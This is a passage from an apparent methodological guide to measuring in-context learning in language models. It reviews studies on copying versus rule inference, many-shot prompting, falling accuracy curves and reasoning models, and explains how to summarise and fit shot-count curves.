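Yang and colleagues tested what drove the answers by blocking the model's attention from the answer position to chosen parts of the prompt. In Pythia 2.8B, blocking attention to the ending that a copying model would reuse made the correct answer more probable than the copied one. In Qwen3 8B, blocking attention to the word in the question that corresponds to "many" made the copied answer more probable. The copying models relied more on the similar example, while the composing models relied more on what the question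 asked for.

The researchers repeated this test on saved versions of OLMo-2 7B from different stages of training. Early on, the similar example had a stronger influence than the question. The question's influence became stronger between 336 and 630 billion tokens. The correct answer did not rank first more often than chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, or 1.8 trillion on a fresh set of items. It took until about 3.6 trillion for the model to write the correct answer 15% of the time. Someone tracking accuracy alone would have dated the change roughly a trillion tokens too late.

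The same order appeared in several other training runs, including OLMo-3 7B, but not in all of them. In an older OLMo run, the balance kept switching until after accuracy had risen. When the task used short codes instead of word endings, the two changes in OLMo-2 7B came at about the same time. The order also did not appear when the researchers fine-tuned a Pythia model directly on the task.

Composing the answer is also an easy form of rule induction, because the prompt gives each ending separately. A harder version omits the lines that give the endings, so the model has to work out the endings from the three combinations. This was the only variation of the prompt in which Qwen3 1.7B and OLMo-2 7B ranked the correct answer first less than 45% of the time.

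A model can also learn this test without becoming better at composition in general. The researchers continued training SmolLM2 1.7B on text, 3% of which was similar exercises with different words and endings. The copied answer's share fell from 82% to nearly zero within 50 million tokens. Five larger models given similar training reached or nearly reached a perfect score but showed no clear gain on other composition tasks. Anyone reusing the published format on a newer model therefore has to consider that its training data may include such exercises.

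The experiment kept the number of demonstrations roughly fixed and used open models with at most 13 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how the results vary with the number of demonstrations or whether they hold for frontier models. To measure that variation, an experimenter could run the same items at several shot counts and plot copied and correct answers separately.

### Removing the most similar demonstrations

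Most existing tasks don't have a distinct copied answer. The experimenter can still check how much the model depends on close matches by removing them. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, did this while building a benchmark called ManyICLBench. For each question, they removed either the 10% of demonstrations most similar to it or the 10% least similar, judging similarity by shared words. They then calculated:

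ratio = score without the least similar 10% / score without the most similar 10%

If a model scores 80% without the least similar demonstrations and 64% without the most similar, the ratio of the two scores is 1.25. A ratio of 1 means that the model scores the same whichever set is removed. The researchers averaged this ratio over seven prompt lengths from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens.

Classification tasks had high ratios, especially those with many labels, such as sorting bank customers' requests. The ratio was lower for sorting relations between speakers in a dialogue. It was close to 1 for mathematics, summarisation, science questions and most other reasoning tasks. The exception was naming a geometric shape from its drawing commands, which is much like classification. The team left out translation and a dataset of emotions.

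Removing similar demonstrations may also remove the only examples of the correct label. To check this, Zou and colleagues replaced the most similar demonstrations with very different ones with the same labels. Classification still had higher ratios than the other tasks, so missing labels did not fully explain the difference.

They call tasks with ratios near 1 "all-sample learning" and interpret them as requiring an understanding of all the examples. But the ratio alone doesn't show this, because removing demonstrations also makes no difference, giving a ratio of 1, if the model ignores them. This is a realistic possibility, since extra demonstrations had no consistent benefit on several of the reasoning tasks. Word overlap can also miss relevant similarities, such as when two mathematics problems use the same method but have different stories.

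A high ratio shows that a classification curve depends partly on how likely the prompt is to contain a close match, so the curve is poor evidence that the model inferred a rule. A ratio near 1 is harder to interpret, because a comparison with the zero-shot score is also needed to show that the demonstrations helped at all.

### Asking for the rule

A model that has inferred a rule should often be able to state it. Two benchmarks from early 2025 test inference from examples, but they require different things of the model.

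*MIR-Bench* (Yan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests whether models can give a function's output for a new input. The functions come from introductory programming exercises, with newly generated inputs and outputs. Models saw between 4 and 2,048 input-output pairs before each test input, which was meant to be slightly harder than those shown, for example by containing a longer list. The best of the 15 models, o1-mini, scored below 70%. For most models, accuracy stopped rising at 256 demonstrations or earlier.

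In one variation, the model had to write a program that captured the rule, and a computer ran it on the new input. The table compares the accuracy of this method with that of direct answers, in per cent, with 16 and with 256 demonstrations. It covers the 300 functions for which the researchers expected many demonstrations to help most. The figures for direct answers were calculated from the differences that Yan and colleagues report.

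| Model | Direct answer, 16 → 256 | Program, 16 → 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.6 → 62.2 | 57.7 → 60.5 |
| GPT-4o | 51.8 → 56.7 | 53.0 → 53.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.6 → 37.8 | 35.0 → 38.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.8 → 55.0 | 46.9 → 48.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.2 → 51.7 | 47.3 → 47.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 36.3 → 35.0 | 42.0 → 42.8 |

On average, the additional 240 demonstrations added 3.0 points to direct answers and 1.7 to programs. This is consistent with part of the direct gain coming from closer matches, which help a model copy an answer but not write down a rule. The evidence is weak because the differences are small, two of the six models show the opposite pattern, and writing a correct program is a skill in itself. The stronger result is that, with 16 demonstrations, most models did about as well writing programs as answering directly, so they could evidently write down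 a working rule for many of the functions.

*InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) scores the rule itself. Its functions change or delete letters in a string according to the letters nearby. A simple one turns "a" into "b" whenever it follows a "b". The prompt gives the number of neighbouring letters that can matter, which the paper calls k but which is unrelated to the shot count. The prompt also contains enough examples for a known algorithm to recover the function exactly. With a two-letter alphabet and rules that span two letters, six examples are enough, one for each string of one or two letters.

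A much harder setting uses four letters, rules spanning up to four letters, and three rules per function. The same method requires 340 examples here, and the models received twice as many. On one of the three classes of function, o3-mini found 73% of the correct rules, but its complete set of rules reproduced all the examples for only one function in ten. GPT-4o found 10% of the rules and never reproduced all the examples. These percentages are rough because each setting had only ten functions, but the gap between the models is large.

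Adding examples made the results worse. When the prompt contained four or five times as many examples as necessary, the models' rules almost never reproduced all of them. Repeating the original examples to make the prompt just as long did much less harm. Hua and colleagues conclude that new data confuses the models instead of leading them to refine their hypotheses.

Another possible explanation is the scoring method. A set of rules passes only if it reproduces every example in the prompt, so each new example adds a chance to fail, although repeated examples do not make the test stricter. A model that writes a list of special cases could pass on the short strings and fail on the longer ones that come later. To find out whether the rules themselves got worse, the experimenter would have to score every set of rules on the same separate strings, whatever the number of demonstrations.

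The newest model tested on either benchmark is o3-mini, from early 2025, so the scores don't show what the best models can do at the end of 2026. GPT-5's gains on the altered arithmetic of *MatheMagic* suggest that later models can infer at least some invented rules. Both benchmarks can generate new problems, so an experimenter can test a current model without relying on published questions.

### Designing the test

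The most useful questions are ones that a copier would get wrong in a predictable way. There are three common ways to hold them out:

- *Combinations.* Show every part but not every pairing, as with the parcels and the invented words. Each part has to appear in the demonstrations, or the rule user cannot answer either.
- *Lengths.* Show strings of up to eight letters and ask about strings of twelve. Long strings can be harder in themselves, so this test also needs a run that states the rule in the prompt.
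- *Ranges.* Show numbers below 50 and ask about larger ones. The demonstrations may leave more than one rule open here. "Double it" and "double it, but never go above 100" agree on every number below 50, so a model that answers 100 for 70 has not necessarily failed to infer a rule.

The formal-language studies described earlier used similar held-out tests, with longer strings or altered grammars. In each case, the experimenter should plot performance on held-out questions separately from performance on ordinary ones. If only performance on the ordinary questions improves with more demonstrations, the model is probably relying on close matches.

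The experimenter can also vary how similar the demonstrations are to the question while keeping their number fixed. Suppose a film review gets the label "foo" if it mentions the film's ending and "bar" if it doesn't. The question is "The ending ruined a good film", so the correct label is "foo". Each prompt contains 16 demonstrations, balanced between the labels, and only the one most similar to the question changes between prompts. The accuracies below are invented to show how two kinds of model might perform on many such questions.

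| Closest demonstration | Mostly copies | Mostly uses the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The ending spoiled a good film. → foo | 95% | 92% |
| I slept through the ending. → foo | 70% | 90% |
| The casting ruined a good film. → bar | 35% | 88% |

The last row is the most informative because the similar wording points to the wrong label. In the first two rows, a model might do better with a close match only because the rule is easier to recognise in familiar words. If accuracy in the last row rises with the shot count, the model is learning not to copy the label of the misleading match.

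The experimenter can also ask the model to state the rule in a separate prompt with the same demonstrations. Asking for the rule before the answer would change the task, since writing it down may help the model apply it. A rule written as a short program is easier to score than one written as a sentence. The score should depend on the program's outputs on held-out inputs rather than its resemblance to the experimenter's own version.

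If the model writes a correct program but gives wrong direct answers, this suggests that it can infer the rule but has trouble applying it. If its direct answers are correct but its program is wrong, it may have copied a similar example, or it may follow a rule that it cannot put into words, as people do with the grammar of their own language. Its performance on the held-out questions helps distinguish these explanations, and so do its mistakes. If the program is slightly wrong and the direct answers are wrong on the same inputs, the model probably used the program's rule, or a similar one, to answer.

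## Adding hundreds of demonstrations, and what it means when accuracy falls

With hundreds of demonstrations, the prompt becomes so long that the score also depends on how well the model finds and uses text far from the question. Some researchers use many-shot classification to test this ability. *Learning how to Forget* (2026), a study of a more efficient way to process long prompts, includes three classification tasks with numbers as labels. The model can learn what each number means only from the demonstrations, which fill its context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. A low score on such a task could mean that the model learns poorly from examples or that it handles long prompts poorly.

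### The first large many-shot study

*Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model with a million-token context window, with up to 8,192 demonstrations in the prompt. The table shows the best number of demonstrations for some of the paper's tasks and the gain, in points, over a few-shot prompt.

| Task | Best shot count | Gain |
|---|---|---|
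| Track whether the number of ones in a 20-digit string is odd or even | 8,192 | 36.4 |
| Classify lists of 64 numbers | 512 per class | 21.0 |
| Judge the sentiment of financial news, with unrelated labels | 2,048 | 18.2 |
| Translate English into Bemba | 997 | 15.3 |
| Plan deliveries by truck and aeroplane | 800 | 15.0 |
| Answer graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 125 | 9.2 |
| Solve competition mathematics problems (MATH) | 125 | 7.9 |

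These figures slightly favour long prompts, because they compare the best of several long prompts with one short one.

The odd-or-even task had the largest gain partly because of its scoring. The model writes one label for each digit, and the answer counts as correct only if all 20 labels are right. If the model got each label right 85% of the time, independently, it would get the whole answer right 4% of the time. At 95% per label, that would rise to 36%.

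Copying whole answers cannot explain the gain, since 8,192 strings are less than 1% of the million or so possible ones. But the rule has just four cases, because each label depends only on the previous label and the next digit. The later demonstrations may have helped the model keep its place in the string more than they helped it find the rule. On the lists of numbers, by contrast, its accuracy roughly followed that of a standard algorithm that copies the labels of the most similar examples.

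Kossen and colleagues found that when the labels were swapped, adding demonstrations eventually stopped narrowing the gap with true-label performance. Agarwal and colleagues got a different result with longer prompts. They rotated the three sentiment labels, so that "negative" became "neutral" and so on. With few demonstrations, accuracy was far lower than with the true labels, but with up to 2,048 it came close. A plateau at a few dozen demonstrations is therefore weak evidence of a permanent limit.

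### Separating length from information

Each new demonstration adds information but also lengthens the prompt. One way to separate the two effects is to repeat the same demonstrations, because this adds only length. Agarwal and colleagues repeated 25 English–Bemba translation pairs to make prompts of up to 1,000 pairs. The score barely changed, but it was much higher with 1,000 different pairs, so the gain came from the new pairs.

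A thousand pairs take up about 85,000 tokens, less than a tenth of Gemini's window. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* reports a similar test with longer prompts. When the researchers ran out of examples, they repeated them to fill more of the window. Scores generally began to fall once the prompt took up more than a quarter of the window, or 250,000 tokens in a million-token window. The fall was especially large in summarising news articles, reasoning about dates and tracking objects.

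Repetition may have effects of its own, however, such as making the model more likely to copy an example that appears 40 times. A second control keeps the original 25 demonstrations and adds unrelated text until the prompt is as long as the many-shot one. Adding the text before the demonstrations lengthens the prompt but leaves them close to the question, while adding it between the demonstrations and the question also moves them further apart. Comparing the two versions shows whether total length or distance lowers accuracy.

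The experimenter should also plot the score against the number of tokens, because demonstrations differ greatly in length. Five hundred bank requests with their labels take up about 14,000 tokens, while 500 news articles with summaries take up about 205,000. Two curves that both turn down at k = 500 may therefore do so at very different prompt lengths.

Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, plotted scores this way for translation into and out of Javanese and Sundanese. They tested two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on prompts from 128 to about a million tokens. Scores levelled off at roughly 16,000 to 65,000 tokens and dropped when the prompt filled between half and all of the context window, sometimes to about the zero-shot level or below. Near the limit, one model's answers also became much longer, a sign that it was no longer processing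 the prompt normally.

They also tried demonstrations with no translations, only instructions and responses in the target language. These helped about as much as at least one of the two sets of translated sentence pairs. Much of the gain therefore did not depend on pairing sentences with their translations. A curve for translated pairs alone would not have shown this.

### Why long prompts help with many labels

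Long prompts are especially useful for classification with many labels. Bertsch and colleagues found that going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised a long-context Llama 2 model's accuracy by an average of 36.8 points across five datasets. One of these datasets has 151 labels. If the labels are equally common, ten random demonstrations have a 6% chance of including at least one with the correct label for a given input. The chance rises to 49% with 100 demonstrations and 96% with 500.

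Bertsch and colleagues then tested whether the model needs to relate the demonstrations to each other. They divided the prompt into blocks and restricted attention so that each demonstration could draw only on its own block, the blocks just before it and the first block. The question could still draw on the whole prompt. On the bank requests, blocks of 50 demonstrations were enough to recover 95% of the model's normal performance. They concluded that long prompts help mainly because they are more likely to contain examples relevant to the question, rather than because the model builds a better general picture of the task.

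Accuracy fell to nearly zero with blocks of fewer than ten demonstrations, so the model needs some nearby examples for comparison. The test does not show whether the model copies one close match or takes a weighted vote among many. Either would help explain why order matters less in long classification prompts, since reshuffling does not remove the relevant examples.

Part of the gain also comes from learning which labels exist. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 demonstrations of the 151-label task and let them write their answers freely. Accuracy levelled off fairly early, but the number of invalid labels kept falling.

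The number of labels also affects where the curve flattens. In *Seeing the Unseen*, most models stopped improving at about 32 demonstrations when they only had to separate illegal advertisements from harmless posts, but with 13 categories they were still improving at 128. A prompt with 32 random demonstrations already has a 92% chance of including an example of the right category, so the models evidently benefited from seeing several examples of each category.

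### When more demonstrations lower the score

In *AdapShot*, Ou, Guo and colleagues (2026) found many cases where accuracy rises and then falls as demonstrations are added. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, dropped from 76% with 256 demonstrations to 73% with 512. The table gives some of their results for Qwen2.5 7B, in per cent. Dashes mark prompts too long for the computer's memory.

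| Task | k = 0 | k = 8 | k = 256 | k = 512 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 20.3 | 54.1 | 78.0 | 76.8 | 66.7 |
| Judge whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 16.9 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 54.2 | 55.0 |
| Solve school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 45.6 | 30.5 | 45.0 | 58.1 | – |
| Solve mathematics problems (MathQA) | 1.2 | 35.0 | 48.3 | 23.2 | – |

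The zero-shot scores on the first two tasks are far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the early rise must be partly due to the model learning the answer format. If each score came from one draw of demonstrations, the later 3-point drop on OpenBookQA could easily be chance, but MathQA's 25-point drop is much too large for that.

Accuracy can also fall when the prompt has relatively few demonstrations. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* tested five models on three datasets with up to 15 demonstrations and ten draws at each count. The best count ranged from 1 to 15. Llama 3.1 8B did best with one demonstration on all three datasets, while Gemma 2 9B did best with 10 or 15. Some of the second-best scores were only slightly lower, and when a curve is nearly flat, which point is highest depends largely on chance. On one dataset, Phi-4-mini collapsed onto a single label with up to five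 demonstrations but matched the best model with 15.

There are four main explanations for a curve that falls or stops rising:

- *Context handling.* The model uses any text less well as the prompt gets longer.
- *Distraction.* The added demonstrations mislead the model, for example because they favour one label or use an unsuitable method.
- *Noise.* The draws at the higher shot count happened to be worse.
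- *A ceiling.* The model is already close to its best possible score. This can flatten a curve but cannot lower it, so a fall from a ceiling needs one of the other explanations.

The controls give different results in each case. The table assumes that the score dropped between 50 and 500 demonstrations.

| Explanation | 50 demonstrations repeated or padded to the length of 500 | Many more draws at both counts |
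|---|---|---|
| Context handling | The score drops by about as much | The drop remains |
| Distraction | Little or no drop | The drop remains, and some sets cause more of it than others |
| Noise | No consistent drop | The drop shrinks towards zero |
| A ceiling | No drop | Both scores stay near the maximum |

Several causes can lower accuracy at once. Suppose a model scores 80% with 50 demonstrations, 78% with the same 50 padded to the length of a 500-demonstration prompt, and 74% with 500 demonstrations. Length then accounts for about 2 of the 6 points lost, and the content of the added demonstrations for the other 4.

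Agarwal and colleagues did not explain the falls in their own study, but their results contain some clues. On XSum, a set of news summaries, the score peaked at 50 demonstrations, which at about 410 tokens each filled only 2% of the context window. The same demonstrations kept raising scores on XLSum, a similar dataset, as their number grew to 500. A general failure to handle long prompts would probably have lowered both scores. With more demonstrations, the model also sometimes added invented dates and times to its XSum summaries, though the demonstration summaries contained none.

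On competition mathematics, accuracy peaked at about 125 demonstrations when people had written the solutions. When Agarwal and colleagues used solutions written by Gemini, keeping only those with correct answers, accuracy levelled off at about 25 demonstrations and did not drop significantly even at 500. Listing the problems without solutions, followed by a standard four-example prompt, worked at least as well as including the human solutions. The human solutions therefore seem a likelier cause of the fall than the number of problems. The probability that the model assigned to human-written solutions of the test problems did not fall along with accuracy. The model may have been learning to imitate the style of the demonstrations, which suited it less well than its own.

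Wrong answers in the demonstrations can also lower accuracy, but usually only when there are many of them. In *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, performance held up fairly well until about a quarter of the demonstrations had wrong answers. Beyond that it dropped, particularly in translation into languages such as Bemba, where the models had less prior knowledge.

### Demonstrations with written reasoning

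Most many-shot studies use demonstrations that pair an input with a short answer. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, added a written solution to each demonstration and tested up to 128 demonstrations. The solutions make the prompts much longer: one geometry demonstration was about 30 times as long as a bank request, so 128 like it take up roughly 100,000 tokens, compared with 3,500 for 128 bank requests.

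Chung and colleagues compared ordinary models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 14B, with reasoning models. The ordinary models improved steadily on classification, but their scores on mathematics and questions about detective stories were unstable and often fell. Chung and colleagues report that the reasoning models QwQ 32B and DeepSeek-R1 improved consistently on mathematics, and that the Qwen3 models improved almost without interruption. The percentage scores at individual shot counts are less regular than these trends suggest.

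| Model and task | k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, geometry | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3 14B, number theory | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3 14B, detective stories | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.2, geometry | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.2, number theory | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2, detective stories | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |

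All of Qwen3 14B's improvement on geometry came between 64 and 128 demonstrations, and GPT-5.2 did not improve. Judging from the scores, the detective-story test appears to have only 154 questions. If so, Qwen3 answered five fewer questions correctly with 128 demonstrations than with 16, and GPT-5.2 answered eight more.

Chung and colleagues also tested whether the models used the reasoning in the demonstrations. They kept every geometry problem and answer but replaced all the solutions with the one from the first demonstration. With 16 demonstrations, this made almost no difference. With 128, it lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 67.0% to 65.8% and Qwen3 14B's from 73.1% to 70.6%. They take this as direct evidence that the models learn procedures from the demonstrations.

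But the smaller model kept most of its improvement when the solutions were irrelevant. Between 16 and 128 demonstrations, Qwen3 8B gained 9.4 points with the proper solutions and 8.1 with the irrelevant ones. Qwen3 14B gained 6.9 and 3.6 points, respectively. At least half of each gain must therefore have come from something other than the matching solutions, such as the problems, the answers or the format. The effect of the matching solutions is also uncertain, because the drops at 128 demonstrations amount to 6 and 12 of the 479 geometry problems in MATH's test set.

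In another test, Chung and colleagues chose demonstrations by how similar their questions were to the test question. The most similar demonstrations worked best on the bank requests, but on geometry, number theory and detective stories they did worse than the most dissimilar or unselected ones. Chung and colleagues explain that two problems can look alike but need different methods, so a similar problem may demonstrate the wrong one. Solutions that a model had written itself also tended to work better than those supplied with the dataset, sometimes even when the model's final answers were wrong. This agrees with Agarwal and colleagues' result on competition mathematics.

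Chung and colleagues put the same demonstrations in five random orders and measured the standard deviation of the scores. The deviation stayed low on classification but increased with the number of demonstrations on the reasoning tasks, for both kinds of model. An evaluation may therefore need more repeats at k = 128 than at k = 16.

To find orders in which the subject changes gradually, they then represented each demonstration as a point in a space where similar texts are close together, and searched for a path through the points with few sharp turns. Ordering 64 demonstrations this way raised GPT-5.2's geometry score by 5.4 points. In the original order, GPT-5.2 scored 76.0% with 16 demonstrations and 75.8% with 128, compared with 81.2% and 76.0% in the smoother order. An experimenter would have seen a flat curve in the first case and a falling one in the second, although the model and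 the demonstrations were the same.

### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models can also get worse with only a few demonstrations. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions to problems similar to the test question. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points and three lowered it by up to 35. The models sometimes copied steps from a problem that only looked the same as the test question, or failed to adapt a useful method. Accuracy partly recovered when the researchers removed the demonstration after the model had finished reasoning but before it wrote its answer.

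These results are compatible with the gains that Chung and colleagues report. Similar problems were also the worst demonstrations in their study. The scores in their tables start at 16 demonstrations, so accuracy could rise between 16 and 128 demonstrations and still end below the zero-shot score.

The effect also depends on the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, tested a simple instruction to solve the problem step by step against a prompt containing three successful solutions. On 500 competition mathematics problems, the solutions lowered Ministral 3 8B's score from 87.5% to 68.1% but raised Gemma 4 E4B's from 67.7% to 77.9%.

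According to Wang, Liang and colleagues, DeepSeek said in 2025 that few-shot prompts with worked reasoning might lower its reasoning models' scores, and it evaluated those models without demonstrations. They also cite OpenAI's guide to its o-series models, which advises against asking for step-by-step reasoning, though that is a separate question from whether to include examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked examples mainly helped strong models of the time match the expected answer format and did not improve their reasoning.

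This advice dates from 2025, and newer models may handle long prompts better. In *EdgeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher on long tasks with a million-token window than with a 200,000-token window, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 points after twelve. But the window held a record of the model's own work, so the result does not show how well it would use hundreds of demonstrations.

Reasoning makes the shot curve harder to interpret because the number of demonstrations can change how much a model computes before answering. When Qwen3 14B's geometry score rose from 66.2% to 73.1%, it also wrote 24% fewer reasoning tokens. Chung and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the procedures and had less to work out. It might also have been imitating the shorter solutions in the prompt.

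With reasoning switched off, its score at 128 demonstrations was 65.8%. Reasoning helps with geometry anyway, so this difference doesn't show that reasoning made the demonstrations more useful. Testing that would require the same comparison at 16 demonstrations. If reasoning added 7 points there too, the gain from going from 16 to 128 demonstrations would be the same with or without it.

A reasoning model can also propose a rule, check it against the demonstrations and try another. It might find a rule from eight examples that an ordinary model needs 100 to pick up. Its accuracy curve would then start to flatten sooner, and a comparison of gains between 8 and 100 demonstrations would make it look like the worse learner. Reasoning may also help the model handle a long prompt. *CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can apply new information from a long text, found that all the models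 did worse as the text got longer, and that extra reasoning helped more of them when the text was long.

The experimenter should therefore run every shot count, including zero, with reasoning on and off where the model allows it, and report the average number of reasoning tokens beside the accuracy. Any limit on reasoning must be high enough for the model to finish, or reasoning that is cut off at one shot count will look like a loss of ability. It also helps to demonstrate the same problems with short answers and with full solutions. If only the full solutions lower accuracy, the model is probably following their reasoning instead of doing its own.

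## Summarising the curve and comparing models

The runs produce a score for each model at each shot count. To claim that one model benefits more from its demonstrations than another, the experimenter usually has to reduce each model's curve to a single number. There are several common ways to do this, and they can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Two curves and seven summaries

Take two invented models with these accuracies, in per cent:

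| Demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Model B | 70 | 77 | 79 | 81 | 83 | 85 |

Seven summaries of these curves split four to three:

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over zero-shot, in points | 30 | 15 | A |
| Gain over zero-shot, in log-odds | 1.25 | 0.89 | A |
| Share of zero-shot errors removed | 43% | 50% | B |
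| Slope, in points per doubling of k | 5 | 2 | A |
| Share of errors removed per doubling of k | 9.6% | 10.1% | B |
| Area under the curve, as average accuracy from k = 1 to 16 | 50% | 81% | B |
| Demonstrations needed to reach 60% | 16 | 0 | B |

The log-odds of an accuracy p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The slopes start at k = 1, and each doubling of k has the same width in the area calculation.

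All of these figures are correct. A doubles its number of right answers by going from 30% to 60%, and B halves its number of wrong answers by going from 70% to 85%. Someone who has to correct each wrong answer by hand may care more about the halving. The share of errors removed also depends on the best possible score. If a tenth of the reference answers were wrong, a perfect model would score 90%, and B would have removed 75% of its avoidable errors, compared with 50% for A.

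If A had started below B and finished above it, A's gain would be larger in points, in log-odds and in the share of errors removed, because all of these scales keep the scores in the same order. When the curves don't cross, the comparison can depend on the scale, so anyone claiming that one model gained more should name the scale and ideally show that the claim holds on more than one.

Differences in performance without examples also complicate published comparisons of how much models gain from them. *Video models are in-context learners* reports that, on some tasks, the first example reduced error more for Seedance 2.5 than for Omni 1.1. But Seedance's error without examples was often about as high as that of the unedited video, so it had more room to improve.

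### Which summary suits which claim

The gain over zero-shot, in points, is a suitable measure for the claim that demonstrations help a model on a task. It is easy to understand and describes the improvement a user would notice, but it includes any gain that comes from showing the model the expected format.

The slope per doubling suits the claim that a model keeps improving as demonstrations are added. Starting at k = 1 leaves out the step from zero to one demonstration, where format effects tend to be largest. In the example, 7 of the 15 points B gained came from the first demonstration, as did 10 of the 30 points A gained. The slope describes a curve well only if the curve is roughly straight when k is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

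The area under the curve is useful for choosing between models when the number of available examples will vary. If that number is known, the score at that shot count is a better measure. The area mostly reflects how high a curve is, so a model that stayed at 70% whatever the prompt would still beat A. Subtracting each model's zero-shot score gives average gains of 20 points for A and 11 for B, which reverses the ranking. The area also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. On a linear axis from 0 to 16, the range from 8 to 16 demonstrations makes up half the area.

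The number of demonstrations needed to reach a target comes closest to what people mean by learning from few examples. Users can also use it to decide how many examples to label. Model A never reaches 80% in this test, so the experimenter should record its result as "more than 16" instead of leaving it out of an average. The estimate is unreliable where a curve is nearly flat. A 2-point error in the score changes the estimated number by a factor of about 1.3 for A, but by a factor of 2 for B, which gains only 2 points per doubling.

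### Fitting a power law

A fitted curve uses all the shot counts instead of just two. *Video models are in-context learners* fits one to results for images and videos, and the same method works for text. In one test, the researchers invented a rule for scrambling the colours of a picture and described it in every prompt. Omni 1.1 was given 0 to 10 solved examples and had to apply the rule to 50 pictures, with ten attempts per picture at each shot count. The researchers expressed its error as a percentage of the error from leaving the picture unchanged. Without examples, the error was about 100%.

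A power law has the form error = a × k^β, which becomes a straight line after taking logarithms:

log₂(error) = α + β × log₂(k)

The procedure has four steps:

1. Average the error at each shot count from k = 1 upwards. Zero has no logarithm, so the zero-shot score stays out of the fit.
2. Fit the line by least squares. The change in error per doubling is 2^β − 1.
3. Draw 50 pictures at random from the original 50, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep every attempt at every shot count for each picture drawn, then recalculate the averages and refit the line.
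4. Repeat step 3 many times (the researchers did so 9,999 times). The standard deviation of the resulting slopes is the standard error of β. If β is more than about two standard errors from zero, a flat line is an unlikely explanation.

Steps 3 and 4 are a cluster bootstrap. The ten attempts on one picture form a cluster, because a hard picture tends to be hard every time. Treating the attempts as independent would make the slope look more certain than it is.

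Omni's error fell by 5.9% with each doubling of the number of examples. At that rate, halving the error would take 11.4 doublings (0.941^11.4 ≈ 0.5), or about 2,700 times as many examples. The test stopped at 10 examples, which is 3.3 doublings from one, and over that range the fitted error fell by only about 18%. The halving figure shows how shallow the slope is, but it is not a forecast.

The line explained 86% of the variation between the averages. This percentage measures how closely the averages follow the line, not how much the examples helped, so a tiny but very regular improvement could produce a higher percentage.

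For a text task, the error is usually 1 minus the accuracy. If every question uses the same ten sets of demonstrations, the experimenter should resample the sets as well as the questions. Otherwise the test does not account for the chance that another ten sets would have given a different slope.

A power law can also hide a large effect. Errors of 40%, 30% and 40% at one, two and four demonstrations give a fitted slope of zero. The video models had U-shaped curves like this on several reasoning tasks, such as predicting where a ball will roll. The fitted line should therefore always appear with the points.

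A summary that leaves out k = 0 can miss most of the gain from examples. In one task, models had to colour each surface in a video according to the direction it faced. Without examples, Omni's average error was 72.4 degrees, or 55.3 after the researchers rotated its answers to correct for using the wrong colour convention. The corrected error was 47.0 degrees with one example and 46.1 with five. The first example evidently helped with more than the convention, but the next four added almost nothing. Seedance's corrected error fell from 60.9 degrees without examples to 49.3 with five.

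The paper interprets a sharp drop at the first example as consistent with task recognition and a gradual decline as consistent with task learning. It also correctly notes that the trend alone cannot distinguish the two.

### A formula with a prior in it

A power law describes a curve without explaining it. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula from the Bayesian account, in which demonstrations shift a model's belief among tasks it already knows. With p(k) as the probability the model gives to the correct answer after k demonstrations, the formula is:

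```
        ρ⁺ × (P⁺)^(K×k + 1)  +  ρ⁻ × (P⁻)^(K×k + 1)
p(k) =  -------------------------------------------
        ρ⁺ × (P⁺)^(K×k)      +  ρ⁻ × (P⁻)^(K×k)
```

- ρ⁺ is the prior, the model's initial belief in the right task, and ρ⁻ is its initial belief in the alternatives.
- P⁺ is the probability of a correct answer if the right task is in force, and P⁻ is the probability of the same answer under the alternatives.
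- K is the efficiency coefficient, which sets how much evidence the model takes from each demonstration.

The earlier worked example, in which belief in the right task starts at 0.01, uses this formula with P⁺ = 0.8, P⁻ = 0.4 and K = 1. With K = 2, half as many demonstrations would produce the same curve. The formula treats all demonstrations as equally informative, so it can describe only an average curve.

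Arora and colleagues compared the Bayesian formula with three others on small models that they trained on artificial text from five sources, the kind of data Xie and colleagues had used. They fitted each formula once to whole curves and once to only the first 5% of the points, from which they extrapolated the rest. The table gives the typical error as a fraction of the average probability. The last two rows show versions of the Bayesian formula that share fewer parameters between sources, or share them differently.

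| Formula | Fitted to the whole curve | Predicted from the first 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 |
| Logistic curve | 0.027 | 0.081 |
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 |
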